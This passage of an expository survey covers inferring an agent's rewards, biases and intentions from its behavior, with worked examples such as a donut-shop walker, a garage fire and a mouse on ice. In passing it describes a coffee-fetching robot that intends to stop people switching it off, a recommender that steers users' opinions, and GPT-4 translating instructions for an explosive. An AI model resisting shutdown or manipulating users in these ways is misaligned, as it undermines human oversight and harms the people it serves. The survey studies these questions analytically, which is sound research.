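All these results assume that the agent discounts later rewards by a constant factor per step. People's choices often fit hyperbolic discounting better, in which a reward $t$ steps away has a weight of $1/(1+kt)$. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Buying it costs 1, exercising costs 16, and enjoying the benefits afterward is worth 30. Going home is worth nothing. With $k = 1$, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

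$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1$$

But once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so going home is better. A person who doesn't foresee this buys the membership and never uses it. A person who foresees it doesn't buy the membership, and a person who sticks to the original plan buys it and exercises. The same reward leads to three different behaviors.

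If an observer assumed a constant discount factor and knew that going home is worth nothing, they could explain the unused membership only by supposing that the person likes buying memberships, or at least doesn't mind paying for them. The observer would mistake buying the membership, which was a failed attempt to improve health, for a goal in itself.

Skalse and Abate show that knowing the right form of discounting removes this mistake but not the ambiguity. In nearly every environment that always ends, any reward has an alternative that produces the same observed behavior but different optimal policies under a constant discount factor. The only exception is when that factor equals the agent's own discount for the first step. The observer can learn that this person will skip the gym, but the behavior alone may not show whether a more patient version of them would go.

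### Wrong models and worst cases

Some errors in the behavioral model matter little. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that an observer who assumes the usual noisily rational agent will still infer a reward with the right optimal policies if the real agent has some chance of taking every action and takes the best ones most often. Suppose an agent takes the better option 70 percent of the time, however much better it is. An observer who assumes $\alpha = 5$ would conclude that the lever is worth about 1.07, whether its true value is 1 or 8.2. The observer would be right that the agent prefers the lever but could be very wrong about how strongly. Mistakes about the discount factor or the odds are more serious, because the corridor and the lever depend on them.

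An observer can also accept the ambiguity and work out how much loss it could cause. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping the whole set of rewards that fit the data and choosing the action or policy whose worst possible loss is smallest. Suppose each of the lever's outcomes is worth between 0 and 2, and a robot has to choose for the agent at the new odds. The lever could be worth anything from 0.2 to 1.8. If the robot always pulls it, the agent could lose 0.7 compared with the safe option. If the robot never pulls it, the agent could miss out on 0.9. The worst expected loss is smallest, at 0.39, when the robot pulls the lever with a probability of 56 percent. If the outcomes could be worth anything from −8 to 10, that loss would rise to 3.6.

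This calculation doesn't require a prior, so it is useful when the observer has no idea which rewards are likely. But it also treats far-fetched rewards the same as plausible ones. When the task is to name a reward rather than choose an action, Lazzati and Metelli propose the one whose greatest distance from any candidate is smallest. For the lever, that reward is 1 for each outcome, which would describe the agent as indifferent between them when it may care about only one.

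## A walker who ends up at the donut shop: agents of unknown rationality

In the lever and corridor examples, the observer knew how the agent turned its reward into actions. With people, an observer usually has to work that out too. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a walker looking for somewhere to eat. The neighborhood has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. The walker takes the shortest route toward the café, turns aside on the way, and eats at a donut shop.

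She may have wanted donuts, but the other branch was closer to where she started, so her route was a poor way to get either donuts or a vegetarian meal. She may prefer the branch she went to, or she may not have known that the closer one was open. Or she may have wanted to eat at the café and given in to temptation.

### Naive and sophisticated walkers

Evans and colleagues model temptation with hyperbolic discounting, as in the gym example, which weights a reward $d$ steps away by $1/(1+kd)$. Skalse and Abate point out that discounting by a constant factor is the only kind that never reverses an agent's preferences merely because time has passed.

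Using invented numbers, suppose that $k = 1$, donuts are worth 10 to the walker, and the café meal is worth 19. The closer donut shop is five steps from the start and the café is eight. After five steps toward the café, she reaches a corner that is one step from the second donut shop and three from the café.

| | Value at the start | Value at the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Closer donut shop | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 | |
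| Second donut shop | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | 10/2 = 5 |
| Café | 19/9 ≈ 2.11 | 19/4 = 4.75 |

The café is the best choice at the start, but by the corner the walker prefers the donuts. A naive agent assumes it will keep valuing its options as it does now, so a naive walker sets off for the café and ends up with donuts. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices correctly. If a ten-step route to the café avoids the corner, a sophisticated walker takes it, because the café's value is then $19/11 \approx 1.73$, still higher than the closer donut shop's. Otherwise, she goes straight to the closer donut shop.

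In the formal model, both types are noisily rational:

$$C(a; s,d) \propto e^{\alpha\, \mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a]} \qquad \mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{U(s,a)}{1+kd} + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big]$$

Here $C$ gives the probability of each action, $U$ is the agent's utility function, and $d$ is the delay at which the agent evaluates the choice. The two types differ only in how they predict their next action $a'$. The naive agent uses $C(s', d+1)$, as if it will still be evaluating the next choice at a delay when it acts. The sophisticated agent uses $C(s', 0)$, the probabilities with which it will act once it reaches $s'$.

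### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

An observer who doesn't know what kind of agent the walker is can treat all of this as unknown. Evans and colleagues write $\theta$ for a complete description of an agent: its utilities, its beliefs about which places are open, $k$, $\alpha$, and whether it is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount at all. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

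with a prior that treats all values within fixed limits as equally likely.

The inference produces a joint distribution, so it shows how one conclusion depends on another. Suppose a walker takes a long route to the café, past a closed noodle shop. She may be avoiding the donut shop, or she may have wanted noodles. If she believed the noodle shop was open, her route is most likely if she likes noodles a lot. If she knew it was closed, the route gives no evidence about her taste for noodles.

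The model can also infer that someone prefers the option she chooses less often. In one example, the walker goes to the donut shop twice and takes the long way round to the café once, and the model assigns a 59 percent probability to her preferring the café. A version without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts and treats the café visit as noise.

A method that assumes an agent is noisily rational will infer a reward whether or not the assumption is true. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that some reward will explain any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, although that reward may not be the agent's own.

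### How people explain the route

Evans and colleagues compared their model with people's judgments. In one experiment, 120 participants first saw evidence from two earlier walks that the walker preferred the café. They then rated explanations for one of the two puzzling routes. The highest-rated explanations were that the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it.

Another 71 participants saw one of the routes without that background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The model's three highest-scoring explanations matched the participants', and it also scored temptation lower, because temptation produces these routes only for a narrow range of utilities. In the example above, a naive walker turns aside at the corner only if the café meal is worth between 15 and 20. If it were worth less, she would go straight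 to the closer donut shop, and if it were worth more, she would walk past the second one.

In the last experiment, 50 participants saw the three walks, and 54 percent inferred that the walker preferred the café. The reported margin of error was 7 points, so an even split is within it. The result shows that many people don't just count choices, but not that most would infer a preference for the café.

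These experiments also can't show that anyone's inference was correct, because the walker in the pictures has no preferences to check it against. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgment.

### Any reward fits any behavior

The model considers only a few kinds of error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer without a list of possible errors. They divide an agent into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all the agent's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward are compatible with an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. To set aside the problem of limited data, they assume the observer knows the whole policy.

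They prove that every reward is compatible with every policy $\pi$ under some planner, because a planner can return $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Behavior alone therefore can't rule out any reward.

For a walker who always picks donuts, Armstrong and Mindermann's method gives three "degenerate" pairs, which all predict her behavior perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | What a robot serving this reward would do |
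|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move toward donuts, 0 for any other | Bring her donuts |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move toward donuts, 0 for any other | Keep donuts away from her |
| Indifferent: makes the same moves whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything, since nothing matters to her |

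The greedy pair looks sensible for someone who really loves donuts, but the method gives a point for whatever the agent does, which would include the naive walker's turn at the corner. An observer who always used this pair could therefore never conclude that anyone had made a mistake.

### Moving the donut shop doesn't help

Amin and Singh's experimental unidentifiability disappears once the observer has seen the agent in the right environments, but only because they assume that the agent chooses optimally. Without that assumption, an observer can reverse the planner and the reward together. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward what $p$ does with its negative. Then

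$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R)$$

in every environment. If the donut shop moves two blocks away, someone who loves donuts and chooses well will walk the two blocks. So will someone who hates donuts and always chooses the worst option.

Paying the walker to skip the donuts doesn't separate the two explanations either. If she takes the money, she may like money and choose well, or hate money and choose badly. An observer who knows that people like money can reject the second explanation, but can't have learned that from choices alone.

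The model of the naive and sophisticated walkers has the same symmetry, because changing the sign of both $\alpha$ and the utilities leaves every choice probability the same. Only the model's restriction to nonnegative $\alpha$ rules out the reversed explanation.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

An observer might hope that a preference for simple explanations would rule out far-fetched ones, such as that the walker hates donuts and always chooses the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair, $K_L(p,R)$, by the length of the shortest program that produces it in a programming language $L$.

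Given any compatible pair, a program can apply the planner to the reward to get the policy, and then build a degenerate pair from the policy. For the indifferent pair, it only has to add a planner that ignores its input and a reward of zero. If these operations take at most $c$ extra bits, then

$$K_L(p_\pi, 0) \leq K_L(p,R) + c$$

where $p_\pi$ is the indifferent planner. This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the same for the other two degenerate pairs, and prove that reversing a planner and reward together changes their complexity by at most $c$.

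These proofs depend on a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which $c$ is small. An observer could instead invent a language in which the true pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair takes millions of symbols, but they would have to know the true pair first.

Even a small $c$ can matter, because under a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit, a difference of ten bits favors the shorter pair by about 1,000 to 1. But in ordinary programming languages, finding the lowest number in a list takes about as much code as finding the highest, so there is little reason to expect the difference to favor the true reward.

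Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalizing slow programs. This doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, because a planner that ignores the reward takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that uses the indifferent planner in some states and the greedy one in others.

Finally, they conjecture that a reasonable pair, one that people would accept as an account of someone's goals and mistakes, is more complex than the degenerate pairs. A reasonable pair would have to specify, for example, how much seeing an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for a product, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and nobody has found a simple method for inferring goals from behavior.

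These arguments show that a reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than its rivals, which have to reproduce the same complicated behavior. If the walker does want things and pursues them imperfectly, the shortest program for her policy might combine those wants and imperfections. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one. But the reversed pair would be about as simple as the true one, so simplicity wouldn't reliably show whether she likes donuts.

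### At least half the worst possible loss

Suppose a robot has to choose the walker's lunch. Either donuts are worth 1 to her and the café meal −1, or the other way round. If the robot brings donuts with probability $q$, its expected loss compared with the right choice is $2(1-q)$ if she prefers donuts and $2q$ if she prefers the café. The two losses add up to 2, so whatever the robot does, one of them is at least 1, which is half the worst possible loss.

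The general proof works the same way. For a reward $R$, let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn, and let $G$ be the total that the robot's policy earns. The robot's loss, or regret, is $M - G$ if the true reward is $R$ and $G - m$ if it is $-R$. These add up to $M - m$, so at least one is $(M - m)/2$ or more. Choosing the reward for which $M - m$ is largest gives the bound. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves it for agents that may receive a false reward signal, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it to inferring rewards from behavior.

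Even the most cautious robot risks at least half the maximum loss, and one that acted confidently on the reversed reward could suffer all of it. But the one-half bound assumes that every reward is still possible, so an observer who can rule some out may do much better.

### Why accurate predictions aren't enough

All the compatible pairs predict the same behavior, so someone who only wants to know where the walker will eat can use any of them. The choice of pair matters when a robot is supposed to make better decisions than she does. Paul Christiano makes this argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

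A more accurate model of the person leads to better imitation, and a perfect one would copy the mistakes too. To improve on the person's decisions, the robot has to separate the mistakes from the rest of the behavior. Christiano therefore calls the model of those mistakes, the error model, "the main affair". He thinks simple error models are good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts there is a clear answer to what a "perfect" human would do.

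The formula for noisily rational choice can also describe an agent that never makes mistakes. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same choice probabilities from an agent that always chooses optimally but has information the observer lacks. The walker's one visit to the café may therefore have been a mistake, or she may have had a good reason to go there that day that the observer couldn't see. A robot trying to help might overrule her if the visit was a mistake, but should not if she had a good reason.

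The distinction between planner and reward also affects what counts as manipulation. Suppose an advertisement gets a regular café customer to eat donuts instead. She may now want donuts, or she may still want the café meal but plan badly because of the advertisement. Armstrong and Mindermann say that a system overrides a person's reward when it puts her in situations where her own choices serve that reward badly. The customer's behavior fits both explanations, so an observer can't tell from it whether the advertisement overrode her reward.

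### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behavior. They argue that people must already share some of these assumptions, since people judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree. The shared assumptions may be enough to explain a detour to a donut shop, but they help less when people disagree about what is rational. Participants disagreed in this way in Slovic and Tversky's study of gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

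An observer who assumes little about an agent's rationality may be unable to learn most of its reward, but a stronger assumption may be false. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an agent that is still learning how to act well. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average loss from mistakes shrinks toward zero, they can learn which action it prefers in each state, but nothing general about how it ranks the others. They might learn that the walker prefers donuts, but not whether she would rather have noodles or a vegetarian meal. Assuming noisy rationality gives guarantees about the whole reward, but a perfectly noisily rational agent would need to know the exact value of every action, and people don't know this.

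We can know that an agent is competent and what it wants without knowing all its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has correctly learned the effects of two treatments. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. The AI's observed behavior fits two sets of causal beliefs, which would lead it to recommend different treatments for these patients. With outcomes scored from 0 to 1, the AI might expect one treatment to do anywhere from 0.4 worse to 0.8 better than the other. In other cases, the range is narrow enough to rule out an unsafe choice.

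### Learning people's biases from data

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. An AI system that wrongly attributes this to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

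Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead. They trained a neural network to turn a maze and a reward into an agent's policy, then used it to find the rewards that best explained the agent's behavior. They assumed that the agent plans the same way in all similar mazes. That assumption still allows the reversed explanation, so each of the method's two versions adds another. One version is given the agent's rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 mazes. The other is given none, but first trains the network to imitate optimal agents.

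They tested these methods on 12 kinds of simulated agents, including naive, sophisticated, shortsighted and overconfident ones. To score an inferred reward, they computed the best plan for it and measured what fraction of the maximum true reward that plan earned. They also tested how well each method predicted actions in mazes with the same rewards but different walls.

| How the method treats the planner | Reward earned, average for all agents | Reward earned, optimal agent | Actions predicted, optimal agent |
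|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes an optimal agent | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assumes a noisily rational agent | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learns from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learns planner and rewards together, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last method predicted the optimal agent's actions best but recovered almost nothing useful about its rewards, as one would expect from Christiano's argument. Recovering the rewards depended on starting near optimal, which is a normative assumption.

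On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming a fixed one, but the neural network planned imprecisely. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact planner designed for an optimal agent, the reward earned for that agent rose to 98.1 percent. The exact planner also earned more than 95 percent for the naive, sophisticated, overconfident and underconfident agents, as long as they made no random mistakes. It did badly with some of the noisy agents, earning only 8.7 percent for the noisily rational one, and averaged 71.9 percent across all agents. The agents were simulated, and real people probably have different biases in different tasks, which would break the assumption that they always plan in the same way.

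A bias can even make a person's preferences easier to infer, if the observer knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so their choice doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

### Evidence other than choices

An observer could also ask the walker what she wanted. Her answer would help if she were honest and understood herself, but the observer would have to assume these things too. Someone who always acts against her own interests might also lie about them.

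*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) makes a more limited assumption. A person showing a robot how to do a task may ignore a feature of the task because they don't care about it or because they didn't think of it. The robot asks for new demonstrations in which the person pays attention to the neglected features. The paper assumes that the person's reward is the same in both sets, but that the new demonstrations reflect it more reliably for the features the robot asked about.

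One could also look at how an agent makes its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a full house who calls her opponent's bet instead of folding. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. If the player were a computer program, its code could show whether it estimates its chances of winning from the cards or from the opponent's behavior, and whether it calls when those chances are good or when they are bad.

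But the observer must know that a variable labeled "probability of winning" really represents that probability, and a brain has no labels. In a comment on a post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes asks whether even a perfect model of a human brain would help. He guesses that Armstrong would say no, unless the observer also had a function that extracts the person's beliefs, preferences and biases from the model.

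## A garage fire and a destroyed car: causal definitions of intended effects

An observer who can't work out an agent's whole reward function may still be able to tell whether the agent brought about a particular effect on purpose. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues propose a way to decide this in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money. The fire also destroys Alice's car, as Bob knew it would.

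The test for whether Bob intended an effect is to imagine that it would happen whatever he did. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, Bob would no longer want to burn down his garage, so he intended to get the payment. If Alice's car were going to burn anyway, he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

Researchers don't agree on a formal definition of intention. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) mentions that Shoham and Leyton-Brown's book on multiagent systems calls the attempt to find one "the road to hell". One obstacle is that people foresee effects they don't intend. Suppose Bob intends to burn the garage and knows that it will burn if and only if the car does. In a logic where people intend everything they know to be equivalent to something they intend, Bob also intends to destroy the car. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) calls this "the problem of side-effects"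 and rejects the rule as too strong. Ward and colleagues avoid the problem by using a test in which they imagine one effect without the other.

### The garage as a causal model

A causal model consists of variables, with arrows from each variable to those it directly affects. In Ward and colleagues' models, the agent sets a decision variable to try to maximize the total of its utility variables. All other variables are chance variables, which may depend on the decision, other variables or luck. Bob's decision has arrows to the payment and the car. The payment has an arrow to Bob's utility, but the car doesn't, because he doesn't care what happens to it.

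Suppose, with invented numbers, that the payment is worth 10 to Bob and that lighting the fire costs him 4.

| What would happen anyway | Worth of lighting the fire | Worth of leaving the garage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 |
| Bob gets the payment | 6 | 10 |
| Alice loses her car | 6 | 0 |

In symbols, let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, $\hat\pi$ an alternative, and $Y$ a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in $Y$ if

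$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies the same condition. The right side is the utility of the alternative when the outcomes in $Y$ happen just as they would have under $\pi$. For the payment, the condition is $6 \leq 10$, which is true. For the car, it is $6 \leq 0$, which is false. The payment and the car together would also satisfy the condition, but the payment does so alone, so the car doesn't count.

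The definition refers to sets because an agent may have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Alice donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5, so donating is worth 7. If she were going to get one of the benefits anyway, keeping the money would be worth only 4, and she would still donate. If she were going to get two of them anyway, keeping the money would be worth 8, and she wouldn't donate. Every pair of benefits satisfies the condition and no single benefit does, so she intends all three. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because adding it to a pair wouldn't change her decision.

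The test counts both ends and means as intended. If lightning were about to burn down the garage, Bob would not need to light the fire, so he intends the garage to burn, although he only wants the money. A robot that fetches coffee likewise intends to get the beans and to stop people from switching it off, because it would skip either step if someone guaranteed that step's result.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The car's destruction isn't on such a path, but even an outcome that is on one may be unintended. Suppose Bob expects to pay Alice 3 for the loss of her car. The loss now affects his utility, but he would still light the fire if she were going to lose the car anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. If he could spare the car by spending 1 more on a careful fire,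 he would. He would then intend the car to survive, because he would choose the cheaper fire if the car were certain to survive anyway.

An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), treats only the best outcomes that could occur under the agent's policy as intended. Ward and colleagues object that an agent may have no influence over these outcomes. They describe a video recommender that gets its best result when a user happens to fall asleep with the app running. Under the earlier definition, the recommender intends only this result, and not the viewing it actually causes. Ward and colleagues instead define intention so that an agent can intend only what it believes it can influence.

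Even if Bob didn't intend to destroy the car, he may still be to blame for destroying it. Lawyers also recognize indirect intent, which covers almost certain side effects, such as the deaths of passengers when someone bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it. Ward and colleagues define only direct intent. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) describes a legal test by Duff that also covers only direct intent. Under Duff's test, people intend the effects without which they would consider the action a failure. Bob wouldn't consider the fire a failure if the car survived. The two tests may give different results for Alice, who might be content with her donation even without the tax deduction.

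### Inferring intentions from behavior

To apply this definition, an observer has to know what Bob believes and how much he values each outcome. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioral version, in which the observer makes an outcome certain, lets the agent know, and watches whether it changes its policy. If $\Gamma(M)$ is the policy that the agent adopts in environment $M$, it behaviorally intends the outcomes in $Y$ if

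$$\Gamma(M) \neq \Gamma(M_{Y_\pi})$$

and no smaller set of outcomes would make it change.

Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioral version agrees with the subjective one if the agent chooses a policy with the highest expected utility under every such change. Lighting the fire is worth 6 to Bob whether or not he is sure of the payment. If an optimal Bob stops once the payment is certain, leaving the garage alone must now be worth at least 6, which is what the subjective definition requires. Conversely, if leaving it alone is worth more than 6, an optimal Bob stops. Ties require a further assumption. If lighting the fire had no downside for Bob, a certain payment would make both choices worth 10, and he might light it anyway. The proof therefore assumes that the agent departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so.

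If Bob doesn't act optimally, the observer could miss an effect he intended or attribute to him one he didn't. If he acts out of habit, he may burn down the garage even after the insurer has paid him, and he will seem not to have wanted the money. If he puts off his plans whenever he gets a letter, a letter with the news that Alice is about to scrap her car will stop him, and he will seem to have intended to destroy the car. The test also can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed agent, who would hate the money and still act just as Bob does.

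Ward and colleagues tried the behavioral test on OpenAI's language model GPT-4 by adding a sentence to a request. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended the user to get emergency help, which seems reasonable.

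In another conversation, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. By the same test, GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it had no such intention. Or it may have recognized their purpose from the start and weighed helpfulness against harm differently after the user mentioned C-4. Either way, the user's added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome, much like the letter to Bob.

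### A mouse on ice

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, look for agents by changing how one variable depends on another. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. Because of ice on the floor, it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

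$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30.

These chances are reversed if the experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10 percent of the time, or if they change the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 percent of the time. A mouse that wants the cheese and knows about either change will start going left. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Pushing the mouse to the left once would not test this, because the mouse can adapt only to a change it has had a chance to learn about.

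Unlike Ward and colleagues' test, this method can separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenters start handing out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. The cheese leads to nothing further in the model, so it counts as an end. But this depends on which variables the model includes. If the experimenters added hunger, the cheese might turn out to be a means as well.

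A system can also produce a useful result by accident. Kenton and colleagues' example is a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. They point out that a method like Orseau and colleagues', which considers only what a system actually does, might count the rock as an agent.

A thermostat doesn't adapt either. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. The same applies to most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because their policies stay fixed after training. To use the method on such a program, experimenters would have to retrain it in the changed environment.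 *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), which adopts Ward and colleagues' definition, also assesses intent at the level of a system's design.

Without such experiments, a causal graph can make a steered variable look like a side effect. Some researchers proposed a recommender that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. In their graph, no path leads from the recommendation through the user's later opinions to the recommender's utility. But Kenton and colleagues point out that engineers usually fit such a model to past clicks, which reflect how recommendations changed people's opinions. If people responded differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By the adaptation test, the recommender is therefore steering the user's opinions.

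Kenton and colleagues prove that their method recovers the correct graph, but the proof requires agents that respond optimally to every change and experimenters who can make any variable depend on its causes in any way they like.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behavior

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a score for how well the hypothesis that a system is optimizing some function of a given variable predicts the system's behavior. In the paper's example, a mouse that always moves in the direction it chooses sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and goes toward it 80 percent of the time.

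To predict behavior from a utility function, they take each average utility that the mouse could achieve and find the most random policy that achieves it. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume as little as possible beyond what is known. For a single choice, it gives the policies of a noisily rational agent at every level of rationality, including negative levels at which the agent avoids the cheese. The score uses whichever of these policies, $\pi'$, best predicts the actual policy $\pi$:

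$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\ln \pi'(D \mid S) - \ln \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here MEG stands for maximum-entropy goal-directedness, $D$ is the mouse's choice, $S$ is what it sees, and $n$ is the number of possible choices. (If there are several decisions, the terms add up.) The best prediction for this mouse is that it goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8, so its score is

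$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A score of 0.19 means each trial multiplies the odds of "cheese" over "random movement" by about 1.2 on average, so 20 trials multiply them by about 47. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 percent of the time also scores 0.19, because the score measures how strongly behavior depends on the cheese, regardless of whether the mouse likes it.

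If the observer doesn't know the utility function, the score for a variable is the highest that any function of that variable achieves. The best-scoring function may not be the true one. MacDermott and colleagues computed optimal policies for an agent in a small grid with a cliff, and varied the number of goal squares. When the goal region was four squares long, the agent scored 18.9 for its true reward and 35.4 for the best function that a neural network found. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its route better than the true reward did.

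### When two outcomes always occur together

Suppose that a bell rings whenever the mouse gets the cheese and at no other time. An observer can then rewrite any utility function of the cheese as a function of the bell, so both get a score of 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues prove a more general result. If the decision $D$ gives no further information about $T$ once the observer knows $S$, then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D) \leq \mathrm{MEG}_S(D)$$

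The bell and the cheese can each be inferred with certainty from the other, so the inequality holds in both directions and the scores must be equal. Bob's fire has the same problem if every fire brings the payment and destroys the car, and neither happens without a fire, because his behavior then scores the same for both outcomes.

The bell's score would still be 0.19 even if the bell were unreliable. Suppose it rings on 60 percent of the trials in which the mouse gets the cheese and on 40 percent of the others. A mouse that wanted to hear the bell would still do best to go toward the cheese, and at some level of rationality it would do so exactly 80 percent of the time.

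Disconnecting the bell so that it rings at random would help show which goal the mouse has. The bell's score would then be zero, because the mouse couldn't affect it. The cheese would keep its score of 0.19 if the mouse still went toward it 80 percent of the time. If the mouse began to move at random instead, the cheese's score would also fall to zero, which would suggest that the mouse had been after the bell. MacDermott and colleagues think that calculating scores under such interventions may separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this for future work.

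The result also depends on which variables the observer scores. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether wanting cheese and olives, but not cheese on its own, is an instance of wanting cheese. If the two always come on the same plate, the scores don't help answer this. They also imagine a mouse searching a grid that contains no cheese. However hard it searches, it scores zero, because nothing it does makes a difference. At the other extreme, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against scoring a language model for the text it outputs.

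A low score may also mean that a system is pursuing a goal badly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore estimates a model's abilities and compares its actual performance with what it would achieve by using them fully. To build a tower of a given height, for example, a model has to measure the blocks accurately. A model that measures badly can still count as fully goal-directed if it makes full use of the abilities it has.

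### Predicting behavior in a new environment

Making a payment certain or disconnecting a bell requires control over the environment. Bellot and colleagues ask what an observer could predict about an agent's response to such changes without making them. The observer here knows the agent's reward, which was the source of uncertainty in the lever example, but is uncertain about the agent's beliefs.

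They assume an AI chooses the option with the highest expected utility under its own model of the world, where utility ranges from 0 to 1. They also assume the AI is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched it. For the medical AI in the previous section, the change is a drug that holds patients' blood pressure at one level, $z$.

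The observer knows how well each treatment works for patients who already have that blood pressure. For everyone else, the AI may expect any result from 0 to 1 once the drug has changed their blood pressure. Let $P_d(z)$ be the proportion of patients on treatment $d$ who already have blood pressure $z$, and $\mathbb{E}_d[Y \mid z]$ their average outcome. If the AI knows nothing else about the patients, the observer can rule out treatment $d^*$ if and only if, for some other treatment $d$,

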